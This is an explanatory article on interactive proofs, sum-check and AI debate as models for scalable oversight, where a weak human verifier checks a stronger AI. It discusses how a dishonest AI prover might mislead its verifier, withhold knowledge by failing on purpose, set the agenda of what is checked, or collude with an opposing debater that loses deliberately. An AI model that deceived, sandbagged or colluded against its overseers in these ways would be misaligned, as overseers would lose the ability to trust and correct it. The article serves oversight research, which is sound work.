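# Interactive Proofs as a Model of Human Authority over Stronger AI Systems

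## Interactive proofs and the question of who decides

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a weak party check the claims of a much stronger party it does not trust. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 as pure theory. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied it to the practical problem in which a person must accept or reject the work of a system that knows far more than the person does.

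The problem comes up as soon as someone tries to train such a system. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a language model learning to write long legal contracts. Training requires verdicts on the model's drafts, and for each verdict a person would have to read the whole contract and judge whether every passage is right. In a similar example, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company might have broken. An expert could read the same pages, but that would take a great deal of time for one training example. If the system is capable enough, the expert may be unable to follow its work even after reading everything. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided are called scalable oversight.

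### The prover and the verifier

Written proofs have long let weaker mathematicians check the work of stronger ones, because a patient reader can check a proof they could not have found. Complexity theorists use the name NP for the class of claims with short written proofs that a computer can check quickly.

Babai's 1990 paper *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* uses a fable to show the power and limits of written proofs. King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, pairing only people who like each other. Merlin, who has unlimited intelligence but whom nobody trusts, sees that this is impossible. He sends Arthur diagrams of all 150! possible pairings (a number with more than 260 digits), with the flaw in each one marked. Arthur could not check them all in the lifetime of the universe, and he suspects a trick. Merlin then finds a shorter proof: 79 of the knights like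 only 78 of the ladies. Arthur checks this quickly, with a little help from the court astronomer, and gives up the plan. He then asks Merlin to seat the knights at the Round Table so that no knight sits beside someone he will fight. This is also impossible, but Merlin has no short proof of it, and Arthur sentences him to hang, then commutes the sentence to confinement in a cave.

Interaction lets Merlin prove more. László Babai introduced one version of the idea in 1985, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) independently introduced another in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. Their paper compares NP to proofs that can be written down in a book, and their own model to proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where the listener can interrupt at the difficult points.

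Their model has two parties. The prover is the powerful, untrusted one that tries to get a claim accepted, and the definition sets no limit on its computing power. The verifier is the weaker party that questions the prover and then accepts or rejects. It is an algorithm that can toss coins, and it must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. If n is that length, the pair must meet two conditions for every number k, once n is large enough:

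- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ when it talks to the honest prover.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whatever prover it talks to.

The largest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim is the soundness error.

Completeness concerns only the honest prover, which follows the protocol, while soundness covers every possible prover, including ones nobody has thought of. The probabilities in the soundness condition come only from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the bound requires no assumption about how often provers lie, or how. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that the verifier need not trust the machine at the other end, or even know what it is, so long as it trusts that its own coin tosses are random.

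A rejection means much less than an acceptance, because a prover that knows a claim is true can still fail on purpose by answering badly or refusing to answer. Neither completeness nor soundness forbids this. Soundness protects the verifier from being deceived into accepting a false claim, but not from a prover that withholds what it knows.

### A worked example: showing that two graphs differ

The best-known illustration comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are the same (isomorphic) if some relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Anyone who knows the relabelling can easily prove that two graphs are the same by giving it to the verifier, who checks it line by line. Proving that they differ is harder. Two graphs with 150 points have 150! possible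 relabellings, too many for Merlin to rule out one at a time, and no one knows a general way to write a short proof of difference. The verifier cannot work out the answer alone either, since a polynomial-time test for sameness would still be a breakthrough, as *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers if We've Seen the Graph* (2026) notes.

With interaction the proof is short. The prover claims that graph A and graph B differ, and each round goes as follows:

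1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick A or B.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
3. The prover replies "A" or "B".
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects the claim if they disagree.

In a small example, graph A is a hexagon, six points in a ring, and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with every point on exactly two lines, so counting these does not tell them apart. Suppose the verifier sends a shuffled copy with the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The prover starts at point 1, follows the lines, gets back to 1 after three steps and answers "B". Shuffling labels never turns two triangles into a ring, so a competent prover gets every round right, and the verifier accepts the true claim with certainty.

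Now suppose the claim is false, and graph B is also a hexagon, with its points numbered in a different order. Six labels allow 720 shuffles. There are 60 ways to number a hexagon, and each arises from exactly 12 of the shuffles, whether the verifier started from A or from B. Any copy the prover receives is therefore equally likely to have come from either graph. Because the copy carries no information about the coin, the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is, and it will be right half the time.

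A soundness error of one half is too high to be useful on its own, but repeating the test reduces it. The verifier tosses a fresh coin for each round and accepts only if every reply is correct. A lying prover survives two rounds with probability 1/4, ten with probability 1/1,024, and 40 with probability below one in a trillion. The rounds can also run in parallel. In the version that Goldreich and colleagues published, the verifier sends m shuffled copies in one message, the prover answers them all in one reply, and the error is at most 2⁻ᵐ.

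Repetition also works for protocols in which the honest prover sometimes fails. Babai explains that it is enough for the prover to win with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false. If the game is played repeatedly and the majority result decides, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of games.

The figure of 1 in 1,048,576 is the chance that the verifier accepts a given false claim, not the chance that an accepted claim is false. If a prover submitted a million false claims and no true ones, the verifier would accept about one on average, and any claim it accepted would be false.

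### Where the verifier's strength comes from

The verifier in this example cannot solve the problem itself, and it never learns how the two graphs differ. Its advantage is that it sets the questions and already knows the answers, because it tossed the coin. From the replies, it learns only that the prover can answer correctly, which no prover could do reliably if the graphs were the same.

Interactive proofs depend on randomness. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary written proof. Goldreich and colleagues observe that interactive proofs without coin tosses reduce to NP. Babai and Moran (1988), in their account of Babai's version of the model, insist that the verifier must toss the coins. A prover who supplied the random numbers could pick ones it had good answers to.

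The graph protocol would fail if the prover saw the verifier's coins, since it could read off the right reply. Yet in Babai's version Merlin sees every toss as Arthur makes it, and Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the two versions have equal power, because any protocol with hidden coins has a counterpart with open ones that takes at most two more messages. The verifier asks different questions in the counterpart, and simply revealing the coins in a protocol that relies on hiding them can break its guarantee. Open coins are safe in the counterpart because the prover cannot foresee a toss that the verifier has yet to make.

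The rules are also fixed before the conversation starts. The verifier only checks whether the prover's letter matches the coin, so it rejects a wrong reply however brilliant the accompanying explanation. This restriction makes it possible to prove results that hold for *every* prover. Nobody could list all the ways a superior intelligence might mislead, but in this protocol they all come down to a choice between "A" and "B". When the verifier is a person, the conversation is seldom this restricted.

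### How AI oversight borrows the picture

Chen and colleagues draw the analogy directly. If the AI model is the prover and the human is the verifier, the result closely resembles what one would want from safe training. The idea entered AI safety through a proposal with two provers. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described a zero-sum contest, now called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. (A judge is the person or model that acts as the verifier in an experiment or in real use.) According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the attraction is that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, not solve the problem. In the idealised mathematical version, such a judge can settle questions far beyond its own computing power. A second line of work uses the roles of prover and verifier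 to train models. In a prover-verifier game, a prover model learns to convince a weaker verifier model, which learns not to be fooled. The hope is that the prover's answers also become easier for people to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that solutions did become easier for human raters to check under time pressure. They also found a loss of accuracy compared with a model trained only to be correct, which Kim and Lee describe in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026).

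Soundness, as defined in 1985, covers all provers, whereas training yields a verifier that has resisted only the provers it faced in training. Debate has theorems of its own, but they concern judges that are algorithms rather than people.

### Two questions

The classical guarantee assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a person reviews a language model's work, the person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question adequately. Small lapses can matter a lot in the graph protocol. Suppose a person shuffles the labels by hand, not quite at random, and the copies reveal enough for a lying prover to name the right graph nine times in ten. The soundness error after 20 rounds is then about 12 per cent instead of one in a million. And if some slip spoils one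 reply in 20, an honest prover gets through all 20 rounds only about 36 per cent of the time. More rounds would lower the soundness error, but they would also make an honest prover less likely to pass unless the person relaxed the rule that every reply must be right.

The claim "these two graphs differ" has an exact meaning, but whether a passage in a contract is right depends on human judgement. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason the classical results do not carry over directly. Those results assume that someone has written the task down as a well-defined computation, and no one has done that for human judgement.

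Even a perfect verifier would leave open the question of who decides. Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the right to make the final decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Arthur has formal authority throughout the fable, both when he drops the marriage plan for a good reason and when he condemns Merlin for failing to produce a seating order that does not exist. A sound protocol would have spared him the second decision. In both episodes, though, Arthur also chose the question. If Merlin chose which claims to bring to court, Arthur could check each one flawlessly and approve only true ones, but Merlin would control what Arthur ruled on. A person who signs a contract drafted by an AI system could be in much the same position if the system chose what the contract would cover, even if every passage passes inspection.

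## What theorems guarantee with one prover

The graph protocol settles only one kind of claim. Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that the kinds of claims a single untrusted prover can establish are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). These include many claims for which no one knows a short written proof.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Because a computer can reuse its memory, a calculation that needs only a modest amount can still take longer than the age of the universe. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length.

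For every such problem, some protocol with a single prover is both complete and sound. The equality also means that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover, however intelligent that prover is. Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a computer with polynomial memory can work out the best possible prover strategy and run through every outcome of the verifier's coin tosses, and so determine whether any prover could convince the verifier.

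### The sum-check protocol

The theorem's proof centers on a protocol for adding up a very long list of numbers. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan designed it, and Adi Shamir extended their work to all of PSPACE. The protocol uses arithmetic in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with totals that wrap around at p as a clock wraps around at 12.

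Thaler's example uses the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz,

where x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. That gives eight combinations. From (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the values of g are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, and they add up to 12. The prover has to convince the verifier of this total without making it compute all eight values.

The prover first sums over y and z while leaving x open, which gives the polynomial 8X³ + 2X + 1. At X = 0 its value is 1, the total of the four entries with x = 0. At X = 1 its value is 11, the total of the other four. The verifier checks that 1 + 11 = 12. It then picks a random element of the field, say 2, and asks the prover to show that the polynomial's value there, 69, is correct. This is another claim about a sum, with one fewer variable, so the two parties repeat the step for y and then for z. No sum then remains, so the verifier computes g itself at the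 point fixed by its random choices.

Now suppose a prover claims a total of 13. The true polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1. The table shows an honest and a lying prover when p = 101 and the verifier happens to pick 2, 3 and 6.

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 12 | Lying prover, claiming 13 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 |
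| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at the random point 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Second message | Y + 34 | 3Y + 34 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Value at the random point 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Third message | 5Z + 16 | 11Z + 16 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Value at the random point 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Verifier's own value of g(2, 3, 6) | 46 | 46 |

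The lying prover passes every check except the last. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give a similar example over a field of seven elements, in which only the verifier's own evaluation of the polynomial exposes the lie.

The prover's false claim could have gone undetected only by chance. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three points, because their difference has at most three roots. The verifier picks its point after the prover has sent its polynomial, so the false polynomial matches the true one there with probability at most 3/p. If they differ there, the prover must defend a new false claim, in this example that the remaining sum is 71 when it is 69. The polynomial being summed has degree 1 in y and in z, so each of the two later rounds adds at most 1/p to the prover's chance of escaping detection. The total soundness error is therefore at most 5/p.

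With p = 101 that is about 5 per cent. Thaler notes that in practice protocol designers use fields with at least 2¹²⁸ elements, which puts the error below one in 10³⁷. The field must also be larger than any possible total, since with p = 101 a claim of 113 would count as the same number as 12.

The verifier saves little work with three variables, but with 100 variables the list has about 10³⁰ entries, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one value of g.

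A question about a logical formula can be translated into a sum. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. Summing the resulting polynomial over all combinations of 0s and 1s gives the number of combinations that make the formula true. For example, a formula can express the conditions for a seating plan in which no knight sits beside someone he will fight. A total of 0 means that no such plan exists, and Merlin could have used sum-check to prove to Arthur that the total was 0.

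### Provers with limited computing power

Unlike Merlin, an AI system can do only a limited amount of work. In Shamir's protocol, the honest prover may need exponentially more time than the computation it is proving, which leads researchers at MIT to ask whether proving is necessarily harder than computing. Oversight needs "doubly efficient" protocols, in which the honest prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less.

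Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built a general interactive proof in 2008 for delegated computation, in which a customer hands a calculation to an untrusted computing service and wants to check the result. It uses only sum-check, applied repeatedly. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the calculation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the calculation's depth, meaning the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. The verifier therefore saves the most work when the calculation splits into many parallel parts, and little when it is one long chain.

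Counting the triangles in a network (sets of three points that all connect to one another) shows the scale of the saving. A network with 2²⁰ points, about a million, has nearly 2 × 10¹⁷ sets of three to examine. In the version that Thaler describes, the prover sends 180 numbers over 60 rounds, and the verifier does roughly as much work as reading the network a few times. These protocols require only the honest prover to be efficient, and they remain sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

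Other protocols are more efficient still because they require only computational soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false claims then exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. In Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, the classic example, the prover uses a hash function to condense a long proof into a short fingerprint. The verifier then picks a few places in the proof at random, and the prover reveals what the proof contains there. The hash function is chosen so that no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint, because a prover that found them could change its proof after learning which places the verifier had picked.

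Accepting computational soundness is a real concession in AI oversight. The guarantee holds only if certain problems are too hard for even the strongest prover, and the overseer has to rely on cryptographers for that assumption.

### When the question depends on a person

Sum-check ends with the verifier computing g at a point such as (2, 3, 6), although the original question concerned only 0s and 1s. This is easy when g is a formula, but when g contains a person's judgement, there may be no value at that point to compute.

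Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a lawyer accepts all of them except 10. Sum-check might require the lawyer's verdict on clause (2, 3), which does not exist. A mathematician could fill the gap with the simplest polynomial that fits the four verdicts, 1 − x + xy, whose value at (2, 3) is 5. If the lawyer had also rejected clause 11, the polynomial would be 1 − x and its value at (2, 3) would be −1. Changing any one verdict changes this value, so the verifier would have to collect all four verdicts, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

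Complexity theorists model a person in this position as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings no one can inspect. A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, using a random oracle, whose answers are chosen by coin tosses and then stay fixed. With probability 1, some problems that are in PSPACE relative to such an oracle have no interactive proof with one prover.

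*Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) constructs an infinite set of true claims of which any valid interactive proof protocol can establish only finitely many. The claims are of a fairly modest kind, in that any false claim of the same form has a short refutation.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, drew a rule of thumb from this failure. In a 2025 statement with Simon Marshall, which Chen and colleagues quote, he says that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. His reason is that we can ask people questions, but we cannot write a person out as a circuit, let alone evaluate one at points of a finite field. A second prover that competes with the first restores the full power of PSPACE for any oracle, which is a large part of the theoretical case for debate.

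Irving presents the rule as a heuristic. He gives no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule concerns messy settings where the verifier is something like a person. Other techniques may work where a stronger verifier is available, as for models trained to prove their own answers correct. A result can also relativise without being useful. A single shared oracle can represent human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out the limits of the machine's intuition.

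A random oracle is also a poor model of a person. Its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another, whereas a lawyer who accepts a clause will usually accept it with two words swapped. The negative theorems rule out protocols that work for every black box, but a protocol might still work by exploiting some regularity in the box or in how the computation uses its answers.

### One wrong answer among thousands

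Computational soundness, which has to hold only against provers with limited computing power, does not make verification efficient for every computation that queries a random oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some such computations of t steps, the verifier must itself make a number of queries proportional to t, so it saves almost nothing over doing the computation alone. The result covers computationally sound protocols even if they use many rounds of interaction and may err a third of the time.

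The proof uses a computation whose result can change if any one of t oracle answers changes. Suppose the claim is true, and reversing the oracle's answer to one of the t questions, chosen at random, makes it false. A dishonest prover can still send the messages the honest prover sent before the change, by running the honest prover's program and supplying the old answer whenever the program asks the reversed question. This takes no more computation than the honest proof, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't protect the verifier. The verifier can detect the change only by asking the oracle the reversed question itself, and if it asks far fewer than t questions, it will probably miss that one.

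The contract example from Chen and colleagues has the same weakness. If the claim is that all 1,000 passages are right, but one is wrong, a person who reads ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of reading the wrong one and would have to read 500 for an even chance.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses the same kind of computation to show that secrecy also suffers. In the graph protocol, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Here the prover claims to hold private evidence that passes a test involving the oracle. A cheating prover can pick evidence at random and act as though the oracle had approved it. The verifier can catch this only by asking the oracle about that evidence, so any protocol that reliably catches cheating must also lead the verifier to the honest prover's evidence. For this computation, the verifier learns valid evidence with a probability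 that does not shrink as the problem grows.

### Spot checks for robust computations

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues avoided the impossibility by restricting which computations they verify. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its result stays the same when someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. (If later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer can also change the later questions.) Robustness makes spot checks useful because a prover must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to change the result.

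Their simplest protocol is computationally sound. With a person as the oracle, it goes as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question for the person, together with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
3. Using Kilian's protocol, it proves that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The fingerprint prevents it from altering them first.
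5. The verifier puts those questions to the person, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the one on the list.

If the claim is false, the prover's list leads to the false result, whereas a list with at most a fraction ε of wrong answers would have led to the true one. So more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 13.6 per cent.

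For ε = 1 per cent, the person answers 200 questions, and the chance of missing every wrong answer is 13.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues state the soundness error more cautiously, as at most 1/2, which leaves ample room for a failure of the cryptography. Asking 1,375 questions would bring the chance of missing every wrong answer below one in a million. These figures are the same whether the full computation calls for ten thousand judgements or ten million. The number of questions depends heavily on ε, however, with the protocol needing 20 at 10 per cent and 2,000 at 0.1 per cent.

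A prover with unlimited computing power could defeat the fingerprint, so Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that uses no cryptography. Its main difficulty is that the verifier never holds the list and has to ask the prover for entries, so the prover might change the list during the questioning. The risk is greater when the questions come in levels, each depending on answers from the levels below, because several slightly different lists might then fit the prover's earlier answers.

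To solve this, the prover sends a checksum for each level before the questioning starts. Each checksum is a string calculated from that level's list of questions and answers using an error-correcting code. The code guarantees that two different lists never share a checksum if both are close to the same third list. Once the prover has sent its checksums, at most one list near the correct one can match them, however much computing power the prover has. The prover then works down from the top level, proving that the entries it reveals follow from the level below and agree with the checksums, while the verifier tests the revealed answers against the oracle.

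This stronger guarantee requires more questions for the oracle. Their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels divided by ε, multiplied by the number of times the verifier wants to halve the soundness error. For ε = 1 per cent, three levels and an error of about one in a million (20 halvings), that comes to 3 × 20 × 100 = 6,000 questions, before constants and logarithmic factors, which are unspecified in the theorem. The checksums also get longer as the number of judgements rises, so the amount the verifier reads now depends on the size of the job.

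### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues can do without robustness if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to ask it only one question. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random field element u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and compares F(u) with the oracle's answer to G(u). Two different low-degree polynomials disagree nearly everywhere, so if F is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point. For the same reason, checking a random point in sum-check almost always catches a false claim. The argument that Barbara and colleagues used doesn't apply here, because changing one answer of such an oracle would change nearly all of them.

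But G(u) is a point in a finite field, and the protocol assumes the oracle can answer it. A database can meet this condition because a computer can extend its entries to a low-degree polynomial, but a person can't, just as the lawyer couldn't judge clause (2, 3). Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. That class might describe people better, but they leave the case open.

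### How robust are human judgements?

When the oracle is a person, these guarantees depend entirely on robustness. In their October 2026 follow-up, Guan and colleagues overcome the same barrier with the same restriction.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn would not mean much. They also suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

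The contract is a hard case for this suggestion because its verdict depends on every passage being right, and repeating the questions does not change that. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages and the majority decides. This protects well against random slips, but a dishonest prover can change the verdict by falsifying only three of the 5,000 answers, all about the same passage. The computation can therefore tolerate no more than two arbitrary changes, or 0.04 per cent of the answers, and 2/ε comes to 5,000 questions, as many as there are answers. However many lawyers judge each passage, the number of questions stays above 4,000, four times the number of passages.

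Redundancy would have to make each passage affect many answers. For example, one could ask of many random halves of the contract whether anything in that half is wrong. A single bad passage would change about half of the answers, but someone would have to read 500 passages to answer each question.

Robustness is more believable when a verdict sums up many judgements. If 80 per cent of a support system's replies are polite, the verdict that most are polite stays the same even if almost 30 per cent of the judgements change. That question hardly needs a prover, since a person could sample some replies and count. The protocol is more useful when a long calculation turns the judgements into a verdict. Even then, the definition requires robustness on every input, and a system whose replies were 50.1 per cent polite would fail it. The verdicts that matter most for safety are often fragile, as when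 one hidden back door makes an otherwise good program unsafe.

The protocols also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that the prover can consult it as often as it likes. People are less consistent, and the protocols are meant to spare them most of the questions, so in practice an AI system would have to predict their answers. An honest system that predicts each answer correctly 99 per cent of the time would pass 200 checks only about 13 per cent of the time, rising to about 82 per cent if its accuracy were 99.9 per cent. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but only if an honest system's mismatches are clearly rarer than ε. Otherwise it cannot distinguish an honest system from one that has falsified just enough answers to change the result.

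If all these conditions hold, the verifier can be confident that the result is the one the person's own answers would have produced. This doesn't guarantee that those answers are good. If a lawyer always misreads a certain type of clause, an honest prover will include the misreading in its list, and the spot checks will confirm it.

No one yet knows how many real tasks qualify. Chen and colleagues say it is still open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols can run efficiently in practice. Their model also assumes that the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the means to carry it out. But people often ask AI systems for things that nobody knows how to break down into steps. No such description exists in those cases, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could cover them.

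## What theorems guarantee with two competing provers

A second prover that argues the opposite side lets a weak verifier settle any question in PSPACE, even when the answer depends on a person's judgement at every step. However, soundness then depends on the provers, because a false claim fails only if the other prover can refute it and tries to. A verifier with one prover doesn't need this condition, since its own coin tosses protect it from any deception.

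### From games to debate

The underlying mathematics predates interactive proofs. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied computations in which some steps succeed if any continuation succeeds, while others succeed only if every continuation does. They proved that such computations can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary computations can solve with polynomial memory, the class called PSPACE. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) restate this in terms of games, with PSPACE as the class of questions about who wins a two-player game of polynomial length in which both players see everything.

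Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published stronger results in 1997 for a verifier that exchanges private messages with two competing provers. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that one turn per prover is enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many turns are enough for every problem solvable in exponential time. The proof for exponential time uses the same algebra as sum-check, so by Irving's rule of thumb it has little bearing on human judges.

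*AI safety via debate* returned to the simpler game, in which every message is public, and made the judge a person. Papers on debate usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In most versions, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The proof treats a debate as a game on a logical formula. In a small example, x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and the claim is that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that differs from y, with at least one of x and y equal to 1. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge checks whether the three values satisfy the formula. Alice wins if they do. The claim is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. Here she can, by choosing x = 1 and then setting z to the opposite of Bob's y. If she chooses x = 0 instead, Bob can win by choosing y = 0. The order of moves matters, because if Alice had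 to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could win every time by copying her z.

A judge can answer harder questions in longer games. A judge alone can answer only questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, since she can supply a short proof for the judge to check. Each further move adds another "for every" or "there is" to the formula that expresses the question, and with polynomially many moves the judge can answer any question in PSPACE.

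Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible debate in turn and reuse the same memory for each.

A calculation that uses little memory but runs for a trillion steps shows why debate covers all of PSPACE. A snapshot of its memory is short enough to write down. Alice claims that the calculation ends in "yes" and states the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states the snapshot in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until, after 40 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. If Alice's claim is true, she can state true snapshots throughout, and the last step will be correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever snapshot she states, so Bob can pick a false half each time until he reaches a step that the judge will reject. The exchange can be written as a formula of the form "there is a midpoint such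 that, for each half, there is a midpoint", and so on.

The same halving works for counting, and *AI safety via debate* uses it to count primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims seven:

1. Alice says that four lie below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice says that two lie from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that one is 8 or 9 and one is 10 or 11. Bob disputes the first pair.
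4. Alice says that 8 is not prime and 9 is. Bob disputes the 9.

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up and that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

Sum-check also splits a total in two at every round, but its verifier can't tell which half is false and needs polynomials for a random check to expose the error. A debate doesn't need them because Bob points to the false half.

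This is also why the theorem relativises. The proof doesn't depend on how any step of the calculation works internally. If the disputed step is "ask the lawyer whether clause 10 is acceptable", the judge asks the lawyer about clause 10, and nobody needs a verdict on clause (2, 3).

### A guarantee that depends on the opponent

The theorem describes optimal play. A judge who has checked one step in a trillion can trust the others only because Bob would have chosen a different step if the error had been there. If Bob picks the false half 99 per cent of the time, he has a 67 per cent chance of picking it in all 40 rounds. If he picks it 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Once he picks a true half, Alice can tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win.

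In a debate, Bob's incompetence can make the judge accept a false claim, whereas a prover's incompetence in the graph protocol could only prevent the verifier from accepting a true one. Collusion can also make the judge accept a false claim, since the judge has no way to tell that Bob has lost on purpose. The zero-sum scoring gives Bob a reason not to lose on purpose, but safety arguments built on debate still have to establish that training produces debaters who play this well.

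The definitions in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explicitly assume that the debater on the correct side follows the protocol. If the claim is true, an honest Alice must win with probability above one half against every possible Bob. If it is false, an honest Bob must keep every possible Alice's probability of winning below one half. Neither condition covers a debate between two dishonest systems.

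*AI safety via debate* relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as something to test. It also illustrates what can go wrong if a debate stops early. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate should end when one side has nothing useful left to add, however confident the judge feels.

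### How much the judge has to read

If both debaters are capable, the judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity, the number of bits the judge must read from the question and the debate.

The method is a form of cross-examination. Any calculation can be broken into elementary steps called gates, each of which combines two earlier values. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts the result or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate and its two inputs, which are one bit each. For a million gates the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

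The judge's own calculation at the end of a debate is also made of gates, so Alice and Bob can argue over that too. The number of bits the judge must read therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, for any question debate can decide efficiently. No debate can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

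The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem, but that is the minimum. In the general method, the number of bits needed depends on the size of the judge's calculation, and a trillion gates would take 43 bits. This is still very few, but it leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write down a trillion values and Bob has to find the wrong one, and the theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power.

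Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination in *Writeup* to stop debaters from changing their story. When Alice makes an ambiguous statement, Bob may later question a saved copy of her that does not know how the debate has gone since. A liar who has not settled the details in advance will give inconsistent answers. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to claims whose written proofs are exponentially long.

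### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 this limit affected debates between people. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems, with knowledgeable debaters and judges who could not solve the problems. Crowdworkers judged poorly at first, so the team accepted only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

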